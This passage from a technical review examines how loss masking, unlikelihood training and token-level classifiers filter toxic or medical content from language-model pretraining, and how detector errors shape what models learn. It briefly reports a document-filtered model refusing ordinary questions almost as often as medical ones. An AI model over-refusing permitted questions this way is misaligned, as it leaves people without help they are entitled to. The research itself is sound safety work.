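In a shorter experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in a training run of 1 billion tokens. More toxic text consistently improved recognition of toxicity in both the toxic baseline and the masked model. It also made both models' output more toxic, but the increase was much smaller with masking. Unlikelihood training did well with small amounts of toxic text but scaled less well than masking. They trained only one model for each setting, so small differences could be due to chance.

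The increase in toxicity under the mask could come from toxic sentences that scored below 0.0001 and so were trained on with the ordinary loss. These probably include implied insults, since FastText relies mostly on individual words. With 16 times as much Reddit text, the model would train on roughly 16 times as many such sentences.

But a mask with no errors might not remove the effect completely, because the model still reads the masked text. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments that replaced some of the words in pretraining text with predictable but wrong ones. Masking the loss at exactly those positions recovered none of the damage, because most of it came from reading the wrong words as context. Labeling unreliable words in the model's input recovered about 40%. Wrong words differ from toxic ones, and SLUNG depends on the model learning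 something from toxic context, but a similar label for toxic sentences might let the model read them without treating them as ordinary text.

### Labels for individual words

Wang and colleagues also tested SLUNG with labels on individual words. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictional authors. They wanted the model to learn facts about these authors without writing their names, as a stand-in for learning from copyrighted text without reproducing it. They labeled only the names as high-risk, so the rest of each sentence kept the ordinary loss.

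GPT-4o graded the answers:

| Model | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Both versions almost stopped writing the names but kept most of the facts. Masking was nearly as effective as unlikelihood, even though it doesn't penalize names. The original model usually copied the name from the question, while the masked model wrote "she" or "he" instead. Training on pronouns probably explains this. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of "she" where a name could also go, the probability of the name falls.

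This suggests that wrongly masking a word can teach the model to avoid it, not just prevent the model from learning it. For example, the model might learn to avoid "refugees" if a mask consistently covered that word but left "they" in the training targets. Sentence-level masks should cause less avoidance because they also cover the alternatives in the same sentence.

Wang and colleagues could label the names easily because they knew exactly which words they wanted to suppress. Toxicity has no fixed list of words, and they didn't try word-level labels on the Reddit documents. A span detector would leave more harmless words in the training targets, but it could miss a sentence such as "Go back where you came from", which a sentence classifier might catch. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It estimates how much each training token contributes to a model's toxicity, selects the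 most influential tokens, and adds a window of neighboring tokens for context. It also limits how many tokens it selects in total, to protect the model's general performance.

Wang and colleagues note that SLUNG works with any classifier and encourage others to try more accurate ones, but they used only Dolma's. They also didn't report how often people agreed with its labels on the Reddit sentences. Soldaini and colleagues checked the classifier for bias between varieties of English by comparing subreddits for different places. The share of comments flagged as toxic differed by less than 5% between any two places. This comparison is a valid test of bias only if comments from each place are equally toxic, and it doesn't measure how many flags were wrong.

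People could label a few hundred sentences from each of the three groups to roughly estimate the classifier's errors. The middle group matters most because the masked version removes all 81 million of its tokens from the training targets, while the unlikelihood version trains on all of them.

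## Rathi and Radford's token classifier as a pretraining filter

In SLUNG's toxicity experiment, every token was given its sentence's score. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier that scores each token separately, and applied it to the whole pretraining corpus. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of other subjects. Medicine stands in for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because models this small know too little about weapons for a test to show whether filtering worked.

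The classifier therefore scores relevance to medicine, not offensiveness. "Insert the catheter" should get a high score and "You stupid idiot" a score near zero. The definition of medical content mostly follows the medical exams that Rathi and Radford later used as tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and the drug industry, but excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery. A developer worried about pandemics might want to include epidemiology, but a more accurate classifier would still exclude it because the definition does.

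### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

Rathi and Radford trained the classifier on examples of medical and non-medical tokens that they got from the internal activity of another language model.

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this vector, $\mathbf{h}$, from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

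$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j f_j(\mathbf{h})\, \mathbf{d}_j, \qquad f_j(\mathbf{h}) \ge 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a fixed direction for feature $j$, $f_j(\mathbf{h})$ is how strongly the token activates that feature, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Many features match a recognizable topic.

Rathi and Radford used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. They dropped features whose descriptions scored poorly on an automatic check, which left 600 medical features. These ranged from one for general health information to one for research data on a single drug, Galafold.

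A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are four or more standard deviations above their average activation. The label then spreads. A token next to a medical one also becomes medical if any of the 600 features is active on it at all, and the program repeats this step until nothing changes. With invented activations, the rule works like this:

| | to | insert | the | catheter | before |
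|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical features at 4 standard deviations or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical features active at all | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Label | not medical | medical, second pass | medical, first pass | medical at once | not medical |

Requiring two features protects against bad descriptions and general health features that also respond to ordinary biochemistry. The spreading step makes the labels cover whole phrases, since a model learns more from "insert the catheter" than from "catheter" alone. Rathi and Radford chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that the labels still contain systematic errors.

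Gemma and the new models also split text into tokens differently. If a Gemma token labeled medical covers only part of a new model's token, that whole token is labeled medical, much like spaCy's "expand" setting.

### A classifier that reads in both directions

To save compute, Rathi and Radford labeled only a sample of 128,000 documents this way, about three quarters of them academic. They then used 8.2 million tokens from that sample, half of them medical, to train a classifier that takes less compute to run.

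The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token. In "The virus spread through the office laptops", nothing before "virus" shows that the sentence is about computers. The final design uses two language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left, and joins their vectors for each token. A linear probe turns the result into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma\bigl(\mathbf{v}^{\top} [\mathbf{h}_t^{\rightarrow} ; \mathbf{h}_t^{\leftarrow}] + b\bigr)$$

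where training sets only $\mathbf{v}$ and $b$ and leaves the two language models unchanged. Rathi and Radford preferred this to retraining the whole network because a probe has less freedom to learn the mistakes in the labels.

They built up the design in steps:

| Classifier | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing general model | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small RoBERTa-style model trained on educational web text | 0.808 | 0.834 |
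| Two-direction pair, 61 million parameters each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Same, with half of its pretraining text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Same, 113 million parameters each | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Same, 224 million parameters each (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Using separate models to read the text in each direction gave the biggest single gain on the test set. Adding text from PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised the validation score slightly but lowered the test score. Rathi and Radford conclude that small specialized models beat large general ones. The pair of 61-million-parameter models supports this, since it beat ModernBERT-large with less than a third of the parameters in total. The final pair is a weaker example because it has more parameters than ModernBERT-large (448 million versus 395 million).

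Scoring still takes little compute compared with training. A common rule of thumb is that scoring a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. By that estimate, scoring a token with the final pair takes about 8% as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model on it, and the share would shrink if the model being trained were larger.

The F1 scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which no person corrected. Rathi and Radford report an accuracy of 0.89. If that figure comes from the test set, an F1 of 0.894 implies that about half of the test tokens are medical. The share is much lower in ordinary web text, so precision would probably be lower there too. If the classifier mislabeled 11% of both kinds of token, precision would be 0.89 on an evenly split set but 0.47 on a corpus in which one token in ten is medical. Actual precision is probably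 higher than 0.47, because much web text has nothing to do with medicine and is easy to classify.

### Filtering tokens or documents

For comparison, Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier of the same design on labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its test F1 was 0.941, higher than the token classifier's, but it was a worse filter. It flagged 18% of the documents in the corpus, and the autoencoder method labeled only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. Many of the documents it didn't flag also contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all documents had none.

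In the first comparison, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of the corpus, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version. When two models were equally bad at predicting medical text, the one trained on token-filtered data was better at predicting biology papers.

Rathi and Radford next compared document and token filtering across the full range of model sizes, with each classifier at the threshold that gave its best F1. They reported the results as a slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

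The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than it looks, because it probably depends on extending the trend below the smallest model. The models' training text grew in proportion to their size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count, and the largest run used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest run's compute would be smaller than any in the series.

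It also applies to removal, which replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, but not to the loss mask, which leaves them in the context. The medical loss is measured on PubMed articles that had been filtered with the autoencoder method to remove unrelated tokens. If that method consistently misses some kind of medical phrase, the phrase stays in the training data but is missing from the test.

Exam questions are a more independent check. On two sets of medical exam questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with filtering scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

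The models also answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the paper's text, the token-filtered models' answers were 4 times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's and 10 times less correct, but the figure caption gives factors of 3 and up to 20. The lower numbers, about 3 for relevance and coherence and about 10 for correctness, are safer to use. One model trained with a loss mask blamed botulism on bullying, peer pressure and social media.

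Removal and masking differed again when Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, while the masked model refused slightly fewer. Neither refused many ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The removal result seems to conflict with SLUNG, where a model needed toxic text in its context to recognize toxicity well. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing a whole topic that is missing from the training data is easier, because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Token-filtered models had trouble telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease, which is consistent with this explanation.

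There is less evidence about filtering dangerous text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline and preserved useful capabilities. The effect was much smaller than in the medical experiments, though the models, tests and filters all differ.

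### Training with wrong labels

Rathi and Radford ran four experiments on how much the quality of the labels matters.

The first added random errors. Starting from the best classifier's labels, they flipped each one with probability $r$ and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, a label ends up correct when it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and got flipped. The error rate is then

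$$1 - a(1 - r) - r(1 - a).$$

With $a = 0.89$ and $r = 0.05$, this is $1 - 0.8455 - 0.0055 = 0.149$. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective when the error rate was low, but further errors mattered less once many labels were wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens are labeled medical. Flipping 5% of the labels puts 5 medical tokens back into training and masks 45 harmless ones. The 5 medical tokens, a twentieth of the medical text, are probably why the filter gets weaker.

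The starting error of 11% is how often the classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels. It includes tokens that the classifier got right but the autoencoder mislabeled, and leaves out tokens that both got wrong. Random flips also spread errors evenly over all words, whereas a real classifier may miss the same drug name every time.

The second experiment lowered the classifier's threshold, trading precision for recall. This can help because it can remove a much larger share of the remaining medical text than of the remaining harmless text. In a corpus of 1,000 tokens, 100 of them medical, a strict threshold might mask 80 medical tokens and 20 others, while a loose one might mask 98 and 300. Moving from strict to loose would cut the remaining medical text by 90%, from 20 tokens to 2, but the remaining harmless text by only about a third, from 880 to 600. A large enough model can still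 learn most of what it needs from the remaining harmless text.

The results roughly followed this pattern. With aggressive filtering, larger models came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else, although performance on non-medical text also suffered. Rathi and Radford conclude that even bad classifiers can be effective filters at a large enough scale. But they varied the threshold only on their best classifier, so the experiment doesn't show that a loose threshold would make a poor one effective. In a separate test, they made six classifiers each flag exactly 20% of the tokens, and the more accurate ones were better filters.

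In the third experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token received the label of its sentence or document. SLUNG used such sentence labels directly in the loss. Rathi and Radford used their labels only to train a token classifier, which then scored each token. When tested against the autoencoder's labels, this classifier did only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. It was also a slightly worse filter, and the gap widened for larger models.

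A classifier can learn from document labels to pick out medical words because a word such as "catheter", unlike "the", appears almost only in medical documents. As with the toxicity classifiers, it can also give high scores to words that are merely common in medical documents, such as "patients" in a passage about hospital parking. Still, this may be the most useful of the four results for topics other than medicine, because a language model can label documents on almost any subject, while a suitable set of autoencoder features may not exist.

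The fourth experiment tested whether a strong classifier can be trained on labels from a weak one. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on pairs of 13-million-parameter models, used them to label new text, and trained the 224-million pair on those labels. The token version did better than the weak classifier that produced its labels, while the document version did consistently worse. One possible reason is that a sample of text supplies far more token labels than document labels, so random mistakes can average out.

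This matters because the labels in these experiments came from models much more capable than the ones being trained. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. The fourth result is mildly encouraging, but both classifiers ultimately learned from the same autoencoder labels.

### Relearning and active suppression

Anyone who has a filtered model's weights can train it on the missing topic. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text 1.8-billion-parameter models needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. Their baseline was a model treated with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. A model filtered by document needed 1.5 times as much text as the RMU model, one trained with a loss mask needed 3 times as much, and one trained with removal needed 13 times as much.

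In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models, as it did when Rathi and Radford filtered medical content. But further training restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even at three billion parameters.

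The two studies seem to disagree about scale. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. Part of the difference comes from how much data the models were trained on. Rathi and Radford gave their larger medical models more data, which makes any fixed amount of retraining a smaller share, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained all their protein models on the same amount.

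In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder by training the model against the topic. They also used medicine and educational web text. They removed the documents with the highest medical scores, up to 20% of the corpus. Then, once every 50 training steps, they took a step that raised the loss on the top quarter of the removed text.

This is a weight of $-1$ in the weighted loss. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, it keeps strongly lowering the probability of tokens that are already improbable.

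Glarou and Jaggi set a loose cutoff for removing text and a strict one for penalizing it, as Wang and colleagues did with their masked and unlikelihood versions. The loose cutoff removed 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. The strict cutoff caught 51% of medical documents, and 94% of the documents it caught were medical. As with the unlikelihood loss, false alarms do more harm with a penalty than with a mask.

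They compared how much medical text a model needed to match the unfiltered model, relative to document filtering alone. They also rebuilt Rathi and Radford's token filter, in its removal version:

| Parameters | Token filtering | Document filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.26× | 3.05× |
| 224 million | 1.51× | 4.07× |
| 521 million | 1.50× | 13.53× |
| 1,030 million | 2.16× | 20.36× |

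Suppression did far better than either filter, and its advantage grew with scale. But the largest model still recovered after only 2.09 million tokens of medical text, equal to about 0.01% of its pretraining tokens.

The table also gives a partial check on the earlier results. At one billion parameters, token removal needed about twice as much retraining as document filtering, compared with almost nine times as much in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models. The difference in model size could explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was deliberately broad and left very few medical documents in the data.

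Glarou and Jaggi then compared suppressing whole documents with suppressing only the medical tokens in them, using two token masks on the 113-million-parameter model. The first mask covered every token that their rebuilt classifier labeled medical, about 73% of the text in such documents. The second covered only the 20% with the highest scores. Suppressing whole documents multiplied the retraining needed by 3.05, compared with 2.94 for the first mask and 2.43 for the second.

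To measure spillover, Rathi and Radford divided the rise in loss on biology papers by the rise on medical papers. The ratio was 1.11 for whole-document filtering, 1.04 for the mask with the weaker resistance and 1.12 for the other mask, so only one mask clearly reduced spillover. All three ratios are above 1, so loss rose slightly more on biology papers than on medical papers in this small model.

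Glarou and Jaggi say the weaker resistance may come partly from noise in the mask, not from working with tokens as such. A mask that misses medical tokens leaves them unpenalized. A simpler explanation is that the masks penalized less text. The documents were also the most medical in the corpus, so a mask had little harmless text to protect. Token masks might help more with documents that mix medicine and other subjects, but Glarou and Jaggi didn't test this or combine suppression with token filtering.

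### Scoring tokens by influence

A topic label is a guess about what a token teaches. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe software that estimates this more directly. Its most accurate method, MAGIC, trains a model while saving enough information to work backward through the whole run. It then calculates how the model's loss on some test would change if the training loss had given a token slightly more weight. With $w_t$ as the loss weight, the token's influence is

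$$I_t = -\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial w_t} \quad \text{at } w_t = 1.$$

A token with positive influence helped the model do better on the test. If the test measures a dangerous capability, the token's influence is very close to the harm score a developer wants. Influence can also be negative, which a topic classifier cannot detect. For example, a token about viruses may make the model worse at answering questions about them.

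Quirke and colleagues took a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered out text on biological threats. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, most of them on that subject, and used MAGIC to score every token by its influence on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% most influential tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for leaving out a random 10%.

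The scores clearly identified tokens that mattered. But Quirke and colleagues don't compare them with the 10% of tokens that a topic classifier would choose, which would probably also beat a random selection. Nor do they report whether other abilities suffered.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Quirke and colleagues retrained a GPT-2 model 400 times and compared the results with each method's predictions. The correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC but 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18 for three methods that need less computation. MAGIC needs access to the entire training run, while the method that scales best to large datasets had the lowest correlation.

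Less accurate scores may not help much. An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, describes a similar test with whole documents. The researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on several behaviors, removed the top 10% and retrained. For every behavior except refusal, this did no better than removing documents at random. This doesn't contradict Quirke and colleagues' result, because their experiment used smaller units of text and targeted knowledge instead of behaviors.

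Computing influence scores also requires training a model on the dangerous text that the filter is meant to remove, because the scores measure what the text taught the model. A developer could do this with a small model and use the scores to filter data for a large one, if the same tokens matter to both.

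## How errors in the scores change what the model learns

All nine sources of scores make mistakes. A mistake's effect on a language model depends on the loss the developer uses and on whether the same words get the wrong score every time. The table lists the sources and their most typical errors.

| Source of scores | What a high score means | Unit | Supervision needed | Measured agreement or accuracy | Typical error |
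|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval span detectors | Raters would mark this text as toxic | Character | Marked spans | Character F1 of 70.8 (winner) | Flags words in harmless comments |
| HateXplain rationales | The word helped justify a label | Word | Highlights from two or three people | Alpha of 0.49 between annotators | Covers group names, leaves out insults |
| Attribution | The word raised a classifier's score | Word | Document labels | Character F1 of 59.9 (SHAP) | Misses a second insult |
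| GeDi | The token is more probable in toxic text | Token | Document labels | Not tested against marked spans | Flags the start of a phrase, not its offensive end |
| Streaming classifiers | The text is unsafe by this point | Token | Labeled responses, plus a way to find the onset | First flag in the right sentence for 86% of responses (Qwen3Guard) | Flags harmless text after the onset |
| Prompted models | The model would quote this as harmful | Span | A prompt | F1 of 0.65 on TRuST (GPT-4o) | Marks too much or too little, depending on the model |
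| Perspective API | People would call the text toxic | Usually a sentence or a whole text | Labeled comments | Precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.55 on OpenAI's test set | Flags mentions of groups, misses implied insults |
| SLUNG's toxicity labels | The sentence resembles toxic comments | Sentence | Labeled comments | Not reported | Covers harmless words in toxic sentences |
| Medical token classifier | The token is about medicine | Token | Autoencoder features with automatic descriptions | Token F1 of 0.894 | Repeats the autoencoder's mistakes |

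Most of these figures aren't comparable. The 70.8 for span detectors and the 59.9 for attribution can be compared, because both are character F1 scores on the same 2,000 posts. The 0.894 for the medical classifier measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels, so it doesn't show that the classifier is more accurate than a toxic span detector. Perspective's figures are for whole texts, so they don't show whether it would flag the right words.

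Agreement figures have the same problem. *ToxiSpanSE* compares its annotators' agreement on spans with an alpha of 0.46 from earlier work, but that figure may be HateXplain's agreement on labels for whole posts.

F1 also depends on how evaluators average it. Suppose one post contains one toxic word and another contains 100, and a detector flags only the toxic word in the first post. The average F1 over the two posts is 0.5. If all the words are counted together, the detector found one toxic word out of 101, and F1 is 0.02. Long spans occur in the SemEval data: *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports an average span length of 2.29 words and a maximum of 176. A language model's loss is summed over tokens, so F1 over all the words is closer to what matters for training than the average over posts.

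### The push on one token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training changes each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. If the target token has logit $z$ and probability $p$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1 - p).$$

The push on the target's logit is minus the slope of the loss:

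$$\text{ordinary loss: } 1 - p, \qquad \text{masking: } 0, \qquad \text{unlikelihood: } -\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = -p.$$

A positive push makes the token more probable. A loss weight $w$ multiplies the ordinary push of $1 - p$, so a weight of $-1$, as in Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps, gives $-(1 - p)$.

| Probability of the token | Ordinary loss | Masking | Unlikelihood | Weight of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
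| 0.01 | +0.99 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.10 |

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a harmless word that the model predicts with probability 0.9, such as "of" after "a piece". Masking removes an upward push of only 0.1 on the word's logit, so the model loses little. Unlikelihood replaces that push with a downward one of 0.9. The common words that hold sentences together are often easy to predict, so false alarms damage them most under unlikelihood. This may partly explain why unlikelihood raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text in SLUNG.

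Missed harmful tokens get the ordinary training push, which is largest for tokens the model gives a low probability. A missed slur gets a push of 0.99 if its probability is 0.01, but only 0.1 if its probability is 0.9. Misses therefore matter most for harmful words and facts the model hasn't learned yet, which are what a pretraining filter is supposed to keep out.

### Random and systematic errors

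A single push doesn't show where the model ends up after many examples. Suppose a word follows some context in a share $q$ of cases, a detector flags a share $f$ of those occurrences, and it never flags the alternatives. If the model can fit this context exactly, its final probability for the word is

$$p_{\text{mask}} = \frac{q(1 - f)}{1 - qf}, \qquad p_{\text{unlikelihood}} = q(1 - f),$$

with a penalty strength of $\alpha = 1$. The first formula just counts the remaining targets. For example, suppose "refugees" follows a phrase in 20 of 100 cases and a detector flags 12 of those 20. The model then trains on 8 cases of "refugees" and 80 of other words, so the probability is 8/88, or 0.09. With unlikelihood, the 12 flagged cases also count against the word, and it ends up at 0.08.

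Random errors have a different effect. If a detector flags 5% of all words at random, the mask removes the same share of "refugees" as of every alternative. The proportions stay the same, and the model merely has 5% less text to learn from. Unlikelihood distorts the probabilities even then. If only two words can follow a context and the detector flags each with probability $f$, the first word ends up at

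$$q(1 - f) + (1 - q)f,$$

because each penalty on one word favors the other. A word with a true share of 0.90 ends up at 0.86 when $f$ is 0.05.

Real networks share parameters across contexts, so errors in one context can affect others. The formulas still explain why two detectors with the same precision can have very different effects. One might spread its false alarms thinly over the whole vocabulary, while the other concentrates them on a few names.

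The detectors in earlier sections mostly make the second kind of error. Schouten and colleagues give an example in which a detector marks "republican" in "republican you are not welcome here" as part of the toxic span. HateXplain's annotators did the same with names of religions, and Perspective flagged African-American English too often. In each case the model learns to avoid a word or a way of writing that is harmless by itself. If a classifier flags most sentences in some dialect, masking them also leaves the model less text from which to learn it.

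When a detector consistently misses one kind of harmful text, the model learns to produce it. Ranasinghe and colleagues list four of the contest's training posts, including "They are silver spoon parasites", which has no marked span, and "You're just silly", in which the raters marked "silly". A mask built from these labels would train the model to call people parasites but not to call them silly. If a detector consistently misses insults without swear words, the model learns to insult people politely, and a toxicity classifier with the same weakness won't flag those insults.

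Random misses leave some harmful text in the training data. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even small increases in the error rate made their filter much less effective. The number of missed tokens grows with the corpus, so more data doesn't solve this. A detector that misses 5% of medical tokens leaves 50,000 in a corpus that contains a million of them, and 50 million in a corpus that contains a billion.

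Some evidence suggests that errors by prompted models behave more like systematic errors than random ones. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had language models mark entities such as people, places and chemicals, then trained small classifiers on the labels. On four datasets, the prompted models had F1 scores of 66.2 to 83.5, the small classifiers trained on their labels scored 65.5 to 84.4, and classifiers trained on clean labels scored 79.7 to 94.8. If the prompted models' errors had been purely random, the small classifiers should have averaged many of them out.

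Changing the prompt also changed the kinds of errors the model made. On one set of news articles, 43% of its errors with a basic prompt were invented entities. With an optimized prompt, 19% of the errors were invented entities and half were real entities in the wrong category. A developer who improves a prompt partway through labeling a corpus could therefore change which words the loss mask removes by mistake.

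### Flagging part of a phrase

If a detector flags only "crap" in "You're a piece of crap", the model still trains on "You're a piece of". It learns to begin the insult, and masking the last word doesn't teach it a better ending. Harmless endings to this phrase are rare. Suppose 90% of the endings are insults and the detector flags 80% of those. Out of 100 endings, 18 insults and 10 harmless endings remain after masking, so the model still finishes with an insult 64% of the time. Unlikelihood training on the flagged endings would lower this to 18%.

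A mask therefore works best where there are many harmless alternatives, as in SLUNG's test with fictional authors, where "she" could replace a masked name. With "You're a piece of", it would be better to mask the whole phrase, so that the model is less likely to start it. Rathi and Radford's labels spread from medical words to their neighbors for a similar reason.

Schouten and colleagues found several kinds of partial match when they analyzed detector errors. In a post that calls someone a "diesel jerk", one detector flagged "jerk" but not "diesel". The word-list program looked for exact matches inside words, so it flagged only the "stupid" in "stupidity", and it also flagged "ho" in "somehow" and "lame" in "blame". Toxic words inside harmless ones appeared in 31% of the word list's errors on the SemEval data, compared with 4% of BERT's.

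The effect of these errors depends on the rule for converting characters to tokens. If "blame" is a single token, expansion masks the whole word because of the false match on "lame", while contraction discards the match. But contraction would also discard the match on "stupid" if "stupidity" is a single token, and the insult would stay in the training targets. Matching only whole words would prevent the false match, and adding related forms such as "stupidity" to the list would prevent the miss.

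Flagging too much instead affects how the model learns harmless words. If the detector marks all of "He is such an ass", a mask removes four harmless words from the loss, but the model can easily learn them from other text. Unlikelihood training would lower the probability of "is" and "an", which the model predicts with high probability in many harmless sentences. Wide spans are therefore fairly safe with a mask, but unlikelihood training needs narrow ones.

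### When harmful text is rare

A detector's precision depends on how common harmful text is. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall, and $a$ the share of harmless tokens that the detector wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1 - \pi)}.$$

Take a million tokens, 1% of them harmful, and a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.70. It catches 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful tokens and misses 2,000. The 8,000 are 70% of all its flags, so it also flags 3,429 harmless tokens, or 0.35% of the harmless text. The table shows what happens if the same detector, with the same $r$ and $a$, scores text with less harm in it:

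| Harmful tokens per million | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3,429 | 70% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 800 | 200 | 3,460 | 19% |
| 100 (0.01%) | 80 | 20 | 3,463 | 2.3% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all of the text was already harmless. To keep 70% precision in the last row, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 29,000 harmless tokens.

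A base rate of 1% may be realistic for online comments. *ToxCCIn* (2021) reports that 8% of Civil Comments posts are toxic, and Schouten and colleagues report that toxic spans cover 13.2% of the average SemEval post. If toxic posts are about as long as others, multiplying these figures gives about 1.1% of the text. Using the SemEval organizers' count of 30,000 toxic comments among more than two million instead would give 0.2% or less. Encyclopedia articles and source code presumably contain much less toxic text.

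A precision of 2.3% may be acceptable for a mask. The mask removes only 0.35% of the harmless text, and if the false alarms are spread evenly, the model loses almost nothing. Unlikelihood training, however, would penalize about 43 harmless tokens for every harmful one. False alarms concentrated on a few words are a problem under either loss. If all 3,463 false alarms fell on 50 words that each occur 100 times per million tokens, the mask would remove 69% of the occurrences of those words.

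These calculations assume that the detector flags harmless tokens at the same rate everywhere, but detectors trained only on toxic posts can do much worse on ordinary text. Schouten and colleagues' BERT detector flags something in 49% of harmless comments. At the 8% toxicity rate from ToxCCIn, 1,000 comments would include 80 toxic ones, and the detector would flag something in about 450 of the 920 harmless ones.

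Screening whole comments first lowers the 450 to about 48. On comments from the same source as the training data, average recall on toxic posts falls only from 87.4% to 84.1%. But the screening classifier can fail on unfamiliar text too. When Schouten and colleagues trained both stages on HateXplain and tested them on the SemEval data, screening reduced the share of harmless comments with false alarms from 40% to 4%, but it also reduced recall from 31.8% to 11.8%, which a developer who checked only false alarms would miss.

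Another option is to add harmless examples to the detector's training data. Difficult ones are probably the most useful. ToxCCIn's training data includes 8,000 posts with low toxicity scores (0.1 to 0.3) that contain words common in toxic posts. These encourage the classifier to use context instead of memorizing the words.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) applies a similar idea to token labels for a streaming classifier. The labels come from autoencoder features that are active on harmful tokens but sometimes also on safe text. A token counts as unsafe only if one of these features is active and the whole text is labeled "unsafe". This removes false alarms in safe texts but not in unsafe ones. If a harmful text is mislabeled as safe, its harmful passages become examples of harmless text.

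### Masked tokens are still context

Even perfect scores wouldn't give a developer full control over what a model learns from a token. A loss weight changes only the loss for predicting that token, but the token stays in the context for every later prediction.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, by Yuan, Lin and colleagues, separates these two effects. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in pretraining text with wrong ones. Random replacements came from the whole vocabulary. Predictable replacements were tokens that a small language model ranked between 10th and 50th given the preceding text, so they sounded plausible but were wrong. The researchers used the wrong tokens as prediction targets, as context, or as both, and measured how much each version raised the loss on clean text.

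Predictable replacements did less damage than random ones when the wrong tokens were only targets, but more when they were only context. This held for GPT-2, SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models that had already been pretrained. A token's own loss therefore poorly predicts the harm it does as context.

Next, Yuan and colleagues tested a loss mask on the predictable replacements. They knew exactly which tokens were wrong, so the mask had no errors. They measured the share of the damage that it recovered:

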